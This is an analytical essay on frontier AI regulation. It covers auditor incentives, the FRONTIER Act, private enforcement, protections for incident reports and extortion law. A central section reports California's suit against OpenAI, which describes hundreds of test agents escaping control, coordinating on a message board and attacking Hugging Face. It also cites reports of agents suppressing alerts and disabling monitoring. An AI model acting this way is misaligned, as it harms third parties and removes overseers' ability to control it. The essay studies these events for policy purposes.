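The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a company sells a high-risk AI system. Most companies can do this themselves. Some biometric systems and many AI components of regulated products, such as medical devices, need a certificate from an outside organization called a notified body. A rival could benefit from challenging such a certificate, because the product can't lawfully be sold without it.

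Frontier models don't need such certificates, but the EU Code of Practice recommends giving outside evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, according to Kodama and Chen. This leaves time for serious testing, but an evaluator could threaten to quit just before launch, which could delay the release by another four weeks. A developer can protect itself by having a second evaluator ready, though it must then share its unreleased model with more people.

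Illinois's annual audits do not have to happen before a release, so a rival would not automatically block a model's launch by disrupting an audit. A bad audit could still give the Attorney General grounds to seek a penalty. A bad audit would matter more if a law also protected certified companies from lawsuits.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It places developers in three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

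| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations; no minimum revenue | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a safety framework; register; have an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

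The bill would count the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have 72 hours to report an incident from when it reasonably believes one occurred. Each day of violation carries a separate penalty of up to $1 million. A report three days late could cost $3 million, more than the roughly $2.1 million that made a ransom worth paying in the earlier example.

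The annual audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law, because methods will change. This approach also makes it harder for incumbents to capture the standard through one vote, as the steel producers did, but a vague standard makes a lenient verifier harder to catch.

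Fathom, an organization that promotes independent AI verification, welcomes the competitive market of verifiers that the bill would create. Competition could improve verifiers' methods and lower their prices, but it could also reward leniency, because each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, as the factories in Gujarat normally did.

The bill has several defenses against this. For the annual audit, it bans financial ties and result-based pay, as Illinois does. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review their independence every year. The verifier must send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer gets no official chance to negotiate changes before the department sees it. The department can also order a new assessment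 to check the findings.

A verifier would lose its license if models it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This discourages leniency, but it gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable problem. Developers would pay for the extra work and could overlook a serious warning among the trivial ones.

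Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers to be honest. The bill shields licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. If a verifier sold a favorable report and the model then caused $2 billion in property damage without injuring anyone, the property owners could not sue the verifier. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to become a verifier, but an exception for proven fraud would expose honest verifiers to little risk. The bill forbids verifiers to lie in their reports but sets no fine for it, so the main penalty is losing their license.

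### Emergency orders, pre-emption and status

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem first. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary could act immediately but would have to explain why in writing.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The Secretary would have to prove the case.

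Members of the public could send incident reports to the department, so a rival could try to trigger an order with false evidence. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A successful deception could therefore keep a model off the market for about six weeks. That delay would be serious, but it is much shorter than the years ViroPharma allegedly gained, and a court fight during a real emergency could do more harm.

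The bill would also override state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. These include the California, New York and Illinois acts, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. But the clause overriding state law bars "new substantive obligations", and states could argue that duties already in force are not new.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

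### Regulation as a burden on smaller rivals

Critics accuse leading AI labs of promoting regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported exempting smaller companies from SB 53 and had no reason to harm startups, which were among its most important customers.

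The economic part of the charge is sound. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 1% of annual revenue from a company earning $500 million, but 0.05% from one earning $10 billion. The federal bill's "large" tier could include a company with about $17 million in annual revenue, and the same audit would take 30% of that. But such a company would be spending at least $333 million a year on AI development, so the audit would add only about 1.5% to its costs. Most startups train no models near the compute threshold and would owe nothing.

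The labs' lobbying does not fit a simple plan to exclude competitors. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before asking California to strengthen it, and New York's legislature dropped its audit requirement under heavy industry influence. Incumbents that wanted audits to keep competitors out would have fought to keep that requirement. Individual labs may still favor rules that cost their competitors more. Antitrust law generally lets them lobby for such rules, so legislators have to judge each duty by its cost and the danger it reduces, whoever supports it.

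Under the House bill, the Commerce Department could raise the compute and money thresholds but never lower them, so large labs couldn't persuade officials to extend the duties to smaller rivals. But officials also couldn't cover a small developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power. Letting officials lower the compute threshold after a public finding of danger would cover that case, though incumbents would then lobby them to do so.

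### Choosing the safeguards

Assigning auditors has the strongest evidence of the remedies here. A regulator could pick one at random from a list of qualified firms and collect the fee from the developer. But few organizations can evaluate frontier models, and one chosen at random may lack the right skills. A workable compromise would let the developer choose its main auditor and have the regulator assign a second to repeat a few tests without warning. EU rules for medical devices now require surprise inspections, which would have made Poly Implant Prothèse's fraud harder to hide.

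Rotating auditors limits how long a friendly relationship can last. US law requires listed companies to change the lead partner on their financial audit every five years, while the EU generally requires them to change the whole firm after ten. Changing firms breaks the financial tie more thoroughly, but each new AI auditor has to learn the developer's systems, and one more firm then holds its secrets. Because so few firms are qualified, changing the lead auditor is the better starting point.

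An auditor who plans to withdraw a certificate should have to give written reasons and identify the evidence. This makes it harder to demand money with a vague threat, because the auditor must eventually justify the threat to someone else. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to give reasons, normally lets the company correct the problem first, and provides for an appeal. Auditors should also have to explain why they restore a certificate, since an unexplained reversal may mean that somebody paid them.

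A hearing before suspension protects a developer from a rival's false evidence, but a dangerous model keeps running during the delay. The federal bill's exception for urgent danger is reasonable because the suspension order expires and a hearing soon follows. However, the Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order, and the bill states no exception for an informant's identity. It also has no whistleblower protections. The bill should let a hearing officer examine a source's identity privately and give the developer the substance of the evidence.

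Deadlines for challenges should follow the FDA reform, but 30 days would be more useful than 150 because a model may no longer be its developer's leading product after 150 days. The release should go ahead in the meantime unless the agency itself finds a danger. Challengers should disclose who is paying them and when they learned of the problem. A rival that withheld its evidence until the week of a launch should lose any right to have the release paused while the agency reads it.

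## Deciding who may sue and how reports may be used in court

A rival that can't get a regulator to pause a release may go to court instead, if the law lets it sue. Legislators therefore have to decide who can sue to enforce an AI safety law. They also have to decide whether an incident report can be used as evidence against the company that filed it, because the answer affects how much companies are willing to write down.

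### Proposition 65

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with at least 10 employees to warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Anyone can sue to enforce it "in the public interest", even if the chemical never harmed them. They must first notify the business and public prosecutors. If no prosecutor takes up the case within 60 days, they can sue for up to $2,500 per violation per day. The person who sues keeps a quarter of any penalty, and a business that loses usually pays their legal fees too.

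The business has to prove that the exposure was too small to need a warning. That takes laboratory tests and expert witnesses, so settling is often cheaper than winning. According to the Attorney General's annual summary, private enforcers settled 582 cases in 2015 for about $26 million, an average of about $45,000 each. Lawyers' fees and costs made up about 68% of that total, and more than 70% of the roughly $30 million in settlements the next year.

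When lawyers receive a high share of the money, the income of the people who choose the targets depends mostly on how many cases they settle, whether or not anyone was in danger. A high share does not prove abuse, because a case that persuades a company to take lead out of a product may end in a small penalty after a lot of honest legal work.

California has changed the procedure several times. Since 2002, people who allege a missing warning have had to certify that they consulted an expert. A 2013 reform lets businesses fix some minor violations, such as a missing sign about exhaust fumes in a parking garage, within 14 days and pay $500. Since 2018, the Attorney General has had to write to both sides if a review of the evidence shows that a claim has no merit. The letter does not block the lawsuit, but it may discourage lawyers from pursuing it.

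These reforms deal better with baseless claims than with arguable ones. The Council for Education and Research on Toxics sued Starbucks and dozens of other coffee sellers for not warning customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted. In 2018, after eight years, a judge ruled against the sellers, some of which had already settled. The next year, the state decided that coffee needed no warning.

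### What public agencies miss

The main argument for private lawsuits is that public agencies overlook violations or choose not to pursue them. In 2005 the Center for Environmental Health, a nonprofit, found lead in children's vinyl lunchboxes and sued several companies under Proposition 65. The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission announced that its own tests had found no hazardous levels. The Associated Press later obtained the records and reported that one in five of the boxes the commission tested contained more lead than medical experts consider safe. The commission maintained that only the lead a child could pick up from the surface mattered, which may be right, but parents could not judge that from the announcement.

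An AI agency could fail in the same way, and it would have fewer specialists than the companies it regulates. But while anyone can buy a lunchbox and send it to a laboratory, most evidence that a model deceived its developer is in the developer's own logs. A private plaintiff would usually have to sue first and then demand the logs through discovery, the process by which each side in a US lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. A rival might value that evidence more than winning the case. Judges can restrict who sees trade secrets, but the rival's lawyers and experts would still learn a lot. Private suits would therefore probably uncover fewer violations in AI than in consumer products, and do more damage.

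### Damages for every fingerprint scan

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or scans of people's faces. People can collect $1,000 for a negligent violation of their rights or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they need not show any injury beyond the violation itself.

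White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its employees scan their fingerprints to get into the computer system and see their pay stubs. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the court held that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 employees, which works out to about 1,800 scans each at $1,000 per scan. The court answered that judges could award less, and suggested that the legislature clarify the law.

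White Castle later settled for about $9.4 million, close to $1,000 per employee. In August 2024 Illinois amended the act so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method. Under that rule, 9,500 employees could collect at most $9.5 million for those scans at the rate for negligent violations, which is close to what White Castle paid.

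The act has also achieved things that public enforcers had not. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over tagging faces in photographs, and shut down its face recognition system later the same year. After the American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, the company agreed to stop offering its database of faces to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. The amendment still allows such cases, but removes the threat of damages so large that a company has to settle even a weak claim.

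### How the count changes the pressure to settle

An AI law could create the same problem without mentioning scans. Suppose it lets private persons collect $2,500 per violation, and a developer with a million users publishes a safety report that leaves out 50 incidents. The developer thinks it has a 2% chance of losing, but a trial would cost it $3 million. To settle, a rational developer would pay up to $3 million plus 2% of the potential damages.

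| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum damages | Most the developer would pay to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report | 1 | $2,500 | $3.00 million |
| Each missing incident | 50 | $125,000 | $3.00 million |
| Each user | 1 million | $2.5 billion | $53 million |
| Each missing incident, for each user | 50 million | $125 billion | $2.5 billion |

The evidence and the chance of losing are the same in every row. Counting by user turns a 2% chance of losing into an expected loss of $50 million, while counting by report or incident leaves plaintiffs with only the cost of the trial as leverage. Making plaintiffs who bring baseless cases pay the developer's legal fees would reduce that leverage, but it would also deter honest plaintiffs with little money.

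Public enforcers can also multiply a small penalty by a large number of violations. California's Attorney General sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh under consumer laws with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. The trial judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications and charged $1,250 for each, or $344 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million in 2022. A legislature can prevent unexpectedly large totals by defining a violation in the statute or capping the total penalty for one course of conduct, though if the cap is too low, a rich company will be willing to pay it rather than comply.

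### Enforcement by the Attorney General alone

SB 53 avoids most of this because only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties. An extortionist can threaten to complain to the Attorney General but can't threaten to collect the penalty. But this leaves one elected official to decide which cases to bring, and that official may lack the staff to investigate or may choose defendants for their fame rather than the danger they pose.

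Plaintiffs may also be able to get around the restriction by using California's Unfair Competition Law. It bans "unlawful" business practices, and courts often let plaintiffs use it to sue over violations of other statutes. Because SB 53 does not rule out private suits, a plaintiff could argue that a developer that breaks SB 53 also breaks the Unfair Competition Law. No court appears to have ruled on this yet.

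Until 2004 anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, even if they had never dealt with the defendant. The Trevor Law Group used it against thousands of small businesses, many of them garages. The firm looked for minor violations in public records, including a state regulator's website, sued in the name of a consumer group it had set up, and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars. The Attorney General sued the firm, and its lawyers gave up their licenses in 2003. The following year voters restricted private suits to people who had lost money or property because of the violation.

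Private plaintiffs under this law can't collect damages or penalties, but they can ask for an injunction. A competitor that could show lost sales might seek one to delay a rival's model. The legislature could prevent this by adopting the New York and Illinois clauses that rule out a private right of action. To keep some of the benefit of private enforcement, it could also require the Attorney General to answer a documented complaint within 60 days and give reasons for declining it. Watchdogs could then criticize a bad decision in public, and nobody would make money from the complaint itself.

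### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, in the first big enforcement case against a frontier developer over a loss of control. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, and the case does not rest on an AI safety law. Pho reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to pass a law too narrow to cover the hack.

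The state makes two main claims in its complaint. The first is that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The second claim is that testing dangerous models in a flawed environment endangers everyone with a computer on the internet. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

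Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and courts disagree about how broadly it applies. California used it to make former lead paint manufacturers pay for cleaning up homes, in a case that ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioid painkillers because it found the law poorly suited to the sale of a product. California's courts have been more receptive to such claims, but no court has yet decided whether testing an AI model can be a nuisance.

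The state also relies on a number that OpenAI gave it. The complaint says that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap does not by itself prove deception, because the two counts may use different definitions, and a minor escape that OpenAI contained at once may not belong in a public report. Whether OpenAI deceived the public depends on whether its statements led people to believe that there were no other incidents.

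Outsiders supplied much of the remaining evidence, starting with Hugging Face, which discovered the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI and third parties have since found similar attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government health databases. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the complaint also describes about 1,200 agents using a makeshift message board, about 700 of which went on to attack Hugging Face. The evaluator METR published the same figures in August.

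California is seeking court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state would have to prove the number of violations at trial. If a court counted 53 missing incidents as 53 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $265,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, as in the surgical mesh case, the penalty could be enormous. The court orders may matter more than a penalty of either size, because they could restrict how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

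*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Google also attacked outside organizations during tests. But an enforcer has to start somewhere, and it is reasonable to start with an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted two and a half days.

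The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. OpenAI says it has been transparent. The Attorney General served a subpoena on 30 September. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. YAC News reports that OpenAI answered a subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents. Both accounts come from the state's side of the case.

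None of this makes the suit an example of abuse. A public official brought it openly, on facts that OpenAI partly accepts. A judge will test the rest, and OpenAI may still win.

### What the suit does to the incentive to disclose

A legitimate lawsuit can still lead other companies to disclose less. OpenAI itself gave investigators the most quoted number in the complaint. The state also cites OpenAI's own publications, including its report that internally deployed agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Boone. A lawyer at another developer might well advise against publishing similar research, or against counting escapes at all.

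The suit also gives companies a reason to disclose more, because the gap between the private and public counts is part of the alleged wrong. A developer that had published all 80 incidents would be much harder to accuse of misleading anyone. Which effect is stronger depends on how likely others are to discover an incident the developer kept secret.

Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a developer $250,000 in expected legal trouble, and that hiding one costs $1.5 million if the incident is discovered. The developer saves money by hiding the incident if the chance of discovery is below one in six. California could raise that chance through audits and whistleblowers, or raise the penalty for hiding. It could also give reports legal protection. If that cut the cost of disclosure to $100,000, the developer would save money by disclosing whenever the chance of discovery was above one in 15.

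These figures are invented, and nobody has yet measured how the suit has changed what developers disclose. The number of incidents they publish over the next year would be weak evidence, because a drop could just as easily result from better safeguards as from developers reporting less.

### The attorneys general's demand

Other states are also preparing for possible lawsuits. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led a letter telling OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the trade publication Forkast, which lists Iowa and 15 other states, the letter covers pre-release models, safety policies and testing procedures, and warns chief executive Sam Altman that failing to keep documents could bring sanctions. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 15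 states demanding transparency and accountability. The attorneys general on Forkast's list are Republicans and California's Rob Bonta is a Democrat, so OpenAI faces pressure from both parties.

US companies must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A preservation letter makes it hard for a company to claim later that it didn't expect one, even though the letter accuses nobody of breaking a particular law. Sending one is also a sensible precaution, because routine deletion could destroy the logs of several hundred agents before anyone reads them.

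Private litigants can send such letters too, and writing one takes an hour. The company may then have to keep enormous logs for years, during which thieves could steal them or other litigants could demand them. A developer needn't obey every demand in full, but it risks serious sanctions if it guesses wrong about what to keep. Courts can help by ruling early on which records matter. Legislators could set a standard retention period for incident logs and protect companies that follow it from sanctions, unless they had received a specific request that a court would consider reasonable.

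### Four ways to protect a report

Existing laws limit the use of reports in different ways. CIRCIA, the pending US rule on cyber incidents, has the most detailed limits. Federal, state and local governments may not take enforcement action against a company using information obtained solely through its report to CISA. A regulator may do so only if it lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report. Courts may not admit the report, or drafts and other documents the company created only to prepare it, as evidence or order the company to hand them over.

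The protection does not cover server logs, emails or anything else the company would have created anyway, so litigants can still obtain them. A company that ignores its duty to report until CISA issues a subpoena gets less protection, because CISA may pass what it learns to prosecutors and regulators if the facts could justify charges or enforcement.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share "cyber threat indicators", such as the signature of a piece of malware or a method of getting past a security control. Companies that follow the act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, can't be sued for sharing them. Governments may not use indicators shared with them to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. The act would cover a description of how an agent broke through a firewall, but probably not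 an account of why managers ignored a warning about the agent.

That law also shows that legal protection for sharing information can lapse. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November for less than three months. A further extension ran to 30 September 2026, so a company should check that Congress has renewed it again before relying on it. Information that a company shared while the law was in force stays protected, but lawyers will advise against sharing more if they can't be sure the protection will exist next month.

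NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System shields people who report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration tried to run such a program in 1975, but pilots did not trust the agency that could take away their licenses. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes the names and publishes the lessons. It has received more than two million reports.

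The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for information about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported to NASA within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover violations that show a lack of competence.

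The EU's Regulation 376/2014 also protects people who report safety problems in aviation, but it makes many reports compulsory. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only through a report, unless national criminal law applies. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of a report. Both protections end if the person committed willful misconduct, or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility. The second exception resembles what US lawyers call gross negligence.

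| | Whom it protects | Main protection | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (pending) | Companies that report to CISA | Report is inadmissible; no enforcement based solely on it | Records that existed anyway; answers to a subpoena |
| 2015 information-sharing law | Companies that share threat indicators | No liability for the sharing | Anything that is not a threat indicator or defensive measure |
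| NASA system | Mostly pilots and other aviation staff | No use of the report; waiver of penalties | Accidents, crimes, deliberate acts, incompetence, recent violators |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | People who report or whom a report mentions | No proceedings over unintentional violations known only from a report | Willful misconduct, severe disregard of an obvious risk, criminal law |

The aviation systems are the most successful of these but the hardest to copy, because they mainly protect a frightened individual who made a mistake, whereas frontier developers are large companies that choose how much risk to take. The aviation rules are therefore a better model for protecting a developer's engineers than for protecting the developer.

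SB 53's reporting section does not limit the use of incident reports in court. A limit like CIRCIA's would not have kept the 80 incidents out of California's complaint, because OpenAI disclosed them to the Attorney General's investigators, not in an incident report to Cal OES. If a legislature also protected disclosures to investigators, a company under investigation could keep its most damaging facts out of court by admitting them first.

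### When a shield becomes immunity

Critics of legal protections for incident reports fear that a company could put every damaging document into its report and then refuse to produce any of them in a lawsuit. American hospitals have tried this under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which protects reports that hospitals prepare for outside safety organizations so that doctors will discuss their errors candidly. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a family sued over a patient's severe injuries and asked for records of similar incidents. The hospital argued that the records were confidential because it kept them in its safety reporting system. Florida's Supreme Court ordered the hospital to produce them, partly because Florida law already required hospitals to keep such records.

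Victims lose the most when a court accepts such an argument. If OpenAI's only full account of the Hugging Face intrusion were in a protected report, Hugging Face might be unable to prove how the agents got in or how long OpenAI took to notice. A broad shield also rewards developers with many serious incidents more than those with few.

The narrower option protects the report but leaves the underlying facts open to everyone. A plaintiff could not show a jury a developer's written statement that "our monitoring failed", but could obtain the monitoring logs and question the engineers under oath. This protects the developer less, since a determined opponent can often reconstruct what happened, but it lets the developer write a frank early assessment without worrying that one careless phrase will decide a trial.

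This option only works if the original records exist, so it has to come with a duty to keep them. The Attorney General may also learn from a report which of a billion log entries to ask for, so the law needs a rule on whether evidence found that way can be used. If such evidence is barred, every trial will include a fight over how the state learned each fact, and a developer could protect itself by reporting everything on the first day. Allowing the evidence makes filing a report riskier for the developer.

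For AI incidents, the state should be able to follow such leads, but a developer that reported promptly should pay a smaller penalty for what the state finds. Private litigants should have to identify the records they want without seeing the report. That keeps a rival or a speculator from using the report to work out which records to request. An injured company like Hugging Face, which has its own logs, would usually know what to ask for without it.

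The protection should end if the developer lied in the report, caused the incident deliberately or showed severe disregard for an obvious risk. Almost every plaintiff will allege severe disregard, so a judge should read the report privately and decide whether that exception applies before the plaintiff sees any of it. This review adds weeks to a case, and some judges will need a technical adviser to understand the report.

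## How a developer should respond to a threat or a hostile report

Limits on how courts can use a report help only a developer that files one. A developer that has just received a threat may have hours to decide whether to file, often before it knows whether the threat is real. It should start these eight steps in order, though most of them will soon be running at once:

1. Preserve the evidence.
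2. Test whether the claim is true.
3. List every reporting duty and its deadline.
4. Bring in lawyers and the police.
5. Report what is due.
6. Answer the accuser or stay silent.
7. Inform the people affected.
8. Record the reasons for each decision.

### From the first message to the first lawyer

To preserve evidence, staff should save the message with its technical headers, stop the automatic deletion of logs, and copy any affected machine before repairing it. If the logs have a gap that starts when repairs began, engineers have probably erased evidence. Staff also need a way to communicate that the attacker can't monitor. Members of Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, an English-speaking extortion gang, have phoned employees while posing as IT staff, collected their login codes and registered their own devices on the employees' accounts, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Resetting a password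 may not remove an intruder who has registered a device this way. If the attacker quotes that morning's internal messages, the channel used to send them isn't safe.

The claim may be false, as 0APT's were. The FBI's *ShinyHunters* (2026), a public warning, describes criminals' claims as "real or exaggerated". Some threats don't come from the gang they name. In July 2026 scammers posing as ShinyHunters emailed people whose addresses the gang had leaked and demanded $2,000 in bitcoin, according to ThaiCERT's *Data Leaked by ShinyHunters Used in Sextortion Email Scam* (2026). The developer should therefore ask for something that only a recent intruder could have. A small genuine sample doesn't prove the whole claim, and a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out an intrusion, especially if nobody can say which dates the logs cover.

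The list of duties should show when each deadline falls and who will file. It should include duties under contracts and insurance policies, which often have their own notice periods. Companies go wrong by checking only the rule the accuser mentioned, so a list that names only one regulator is probably incomplete. Some duties also continue after the first notice. According to Kodama and Chen, the EU Code requires a developer to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

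Paying a ransom can create new duties. New York's financial regulator requires the companies it supervises to report a payment within 24 hours and justify it within 30 days, according to *Ransomware in 2026* (2026), an article by the law firm Covington. That rule probably covers few AI developers, but the pending CIRCIA rule could cover some of them.

A developer should tell its lawyers and the police about the threat on the first day. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg cites IBM figures showing that 40% of ransomware victims involved law enforcement in 2025, down from 53% the year before. Involving law enforcement shortened the time to contain a breach by 16 days on average and saved about $1 million, and 63% of the victims who did so avoided paying a ransom. The firm gives no payment rate for the other victims, and companies that plan to pay quietly may avoid the police, so the 63% figure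 is weak evidence that involving law enforcement prevents payment.

Calling the FBI doesn't usually satisfy a duty to notify a regulator. SB 53's 24-hour warning of imminent danger is an exception, because the developer sends it to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, which can be the police.

An outside negotiator may be working with the attacker. *US Ransomware Negotiator Suspected of Helping ShinyHunters Extort Victims* (Waqas, 2026) reports that in October 2026 federal investigators suspected a US ransomware negotiator of helping ShinyHunters run an extortion site used against nearly 100 organizations. That is only a suspicion, but a developer should avoid telling a negotiator the most it would pay or the limit of its insurance. If the demand suddenly matches the insurance limit, someone has leaked it or the attacker has read the policy.

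### From the report to the record

The developer should file each report on time even if facts are missing, and label what it doesn't know. A tenth draft on deadline day is a sign that people are waiting for certainty. The developer also needs to reread what it has already told regulators, because an incident can make an earlier answer false.

A developer should send an extortionist at most a short reply saying that it won't pay. Further messages reveal what the developer fears, and if the demands keep changing, the conversation has gone on too long. The developer should never offer anyone money not to contact an authority. It should give a proper answer to a watchdog or customer who makes an accusation without demanding anything.

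The developer should tell customers, partners and staff about the incident before a journalist calls them. The usual mistake is to announce, before anyone has checked, that nobody took any data. If the company then has to issue a correction, it loses more trust than it would have by saying early on that it didn't know yet.

Staff should record what the developer knew at each decision, which alternatives it considered and why it chose as it did. Signatories of the EU Code must keep incident documentation for at least five years. Entries without times, or in a file created after the outcome was known, will look like excuses. To correct an entry, staff should add a new one and leave the original unchanged.

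### When a threat to report is extortion

Under US federal law, it is blackmail to demand or receive money "under a threat of informing, or as a consideration for not informing", about a violation of federal law. The maximum sentence is a year in prison. The statute, published on govinfo, makes no exception for accurate accusations. It also covers a person who accepts money for silence, even if the company offered it.

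A threat to report a missing SEC filing could qualify as blackmail under federal law, but a threat to report a violation of SB 53 could not, because SB 53 is a state law. State extortion law can be broader, as the criminal defense firm Eisner Gorin notes. California's law covers threats to accuse someone of a crime or expose a secret. Violations of SB 53 carry civil penalties, so a prosecutor would probably rely on the threat to expose a secret. A hacker who demands money to keep stolen files private also breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, whatever the files contain.

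The blackmail statute does not apply to a threat that has no connection to money or anything else of value, so an engineer who says "turn the monitoring back on or I'll go to the Attorney General" is not a blackmailer. Ordinary settlement demands are also legal. But in *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), California's Supreme Court found that a lawyer committed extortion when he demanded a large payment from the dancer Michael Flatley and threatened, among other things, to report unrelated tax and immigration offenses.

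### When paying for silence is a crime

Paying an extortionist is usually legal in the United States unless sanctions forbid it, but two federal crimes can apply to a cover-up. Misprision of a felony means concealing a known federal felony instead of promptly reporting it to the authorities. Courts generally require an active step, such as creating a false document, rather than silence alone. Obstruction means corruptly trying to impede a known federal agency proceeding. The maximum sentences are three years for misprision and usually five for obstruction.

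Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief from 2015 to 2017, committed both. In 2014 a hacker found a login key for Uber's cloud storage in publicly visible code and downloaded data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, helped Uber respond to it and testified under oath in November 2016.

Ten days later, a hacker emailed Sullivan to say Uber had been breached again. Two hackers had found the same kind of key in Uber's private code and downloaded records of about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers. They wanted a six-figure payment for their silence. Sullivan's team confirmed the breach within 24 hours, according to *Former Chief Security Officer For Uber Charged With Obstruction Of Justice*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

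Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". In December Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program, though they refused to give their names. The hackers signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. After Uber's staff identified them, the hackers signed new agreements under their real names, which repeated the false statement. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreements. He did not tell Uber's general counsel, although he told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't.

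In 2017, Uber's next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked Sullivan about the incident. Sullivan said the hackers had taken nothing, and cut details of the stolen data from a summary his team had prepared. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November. The FTC withdrew its proposed settlement and drafted a stricter one. By then the hackers had broken into other technology companies, which they might not have been able to do if Uber had gone to the police.

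A jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the same office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*.

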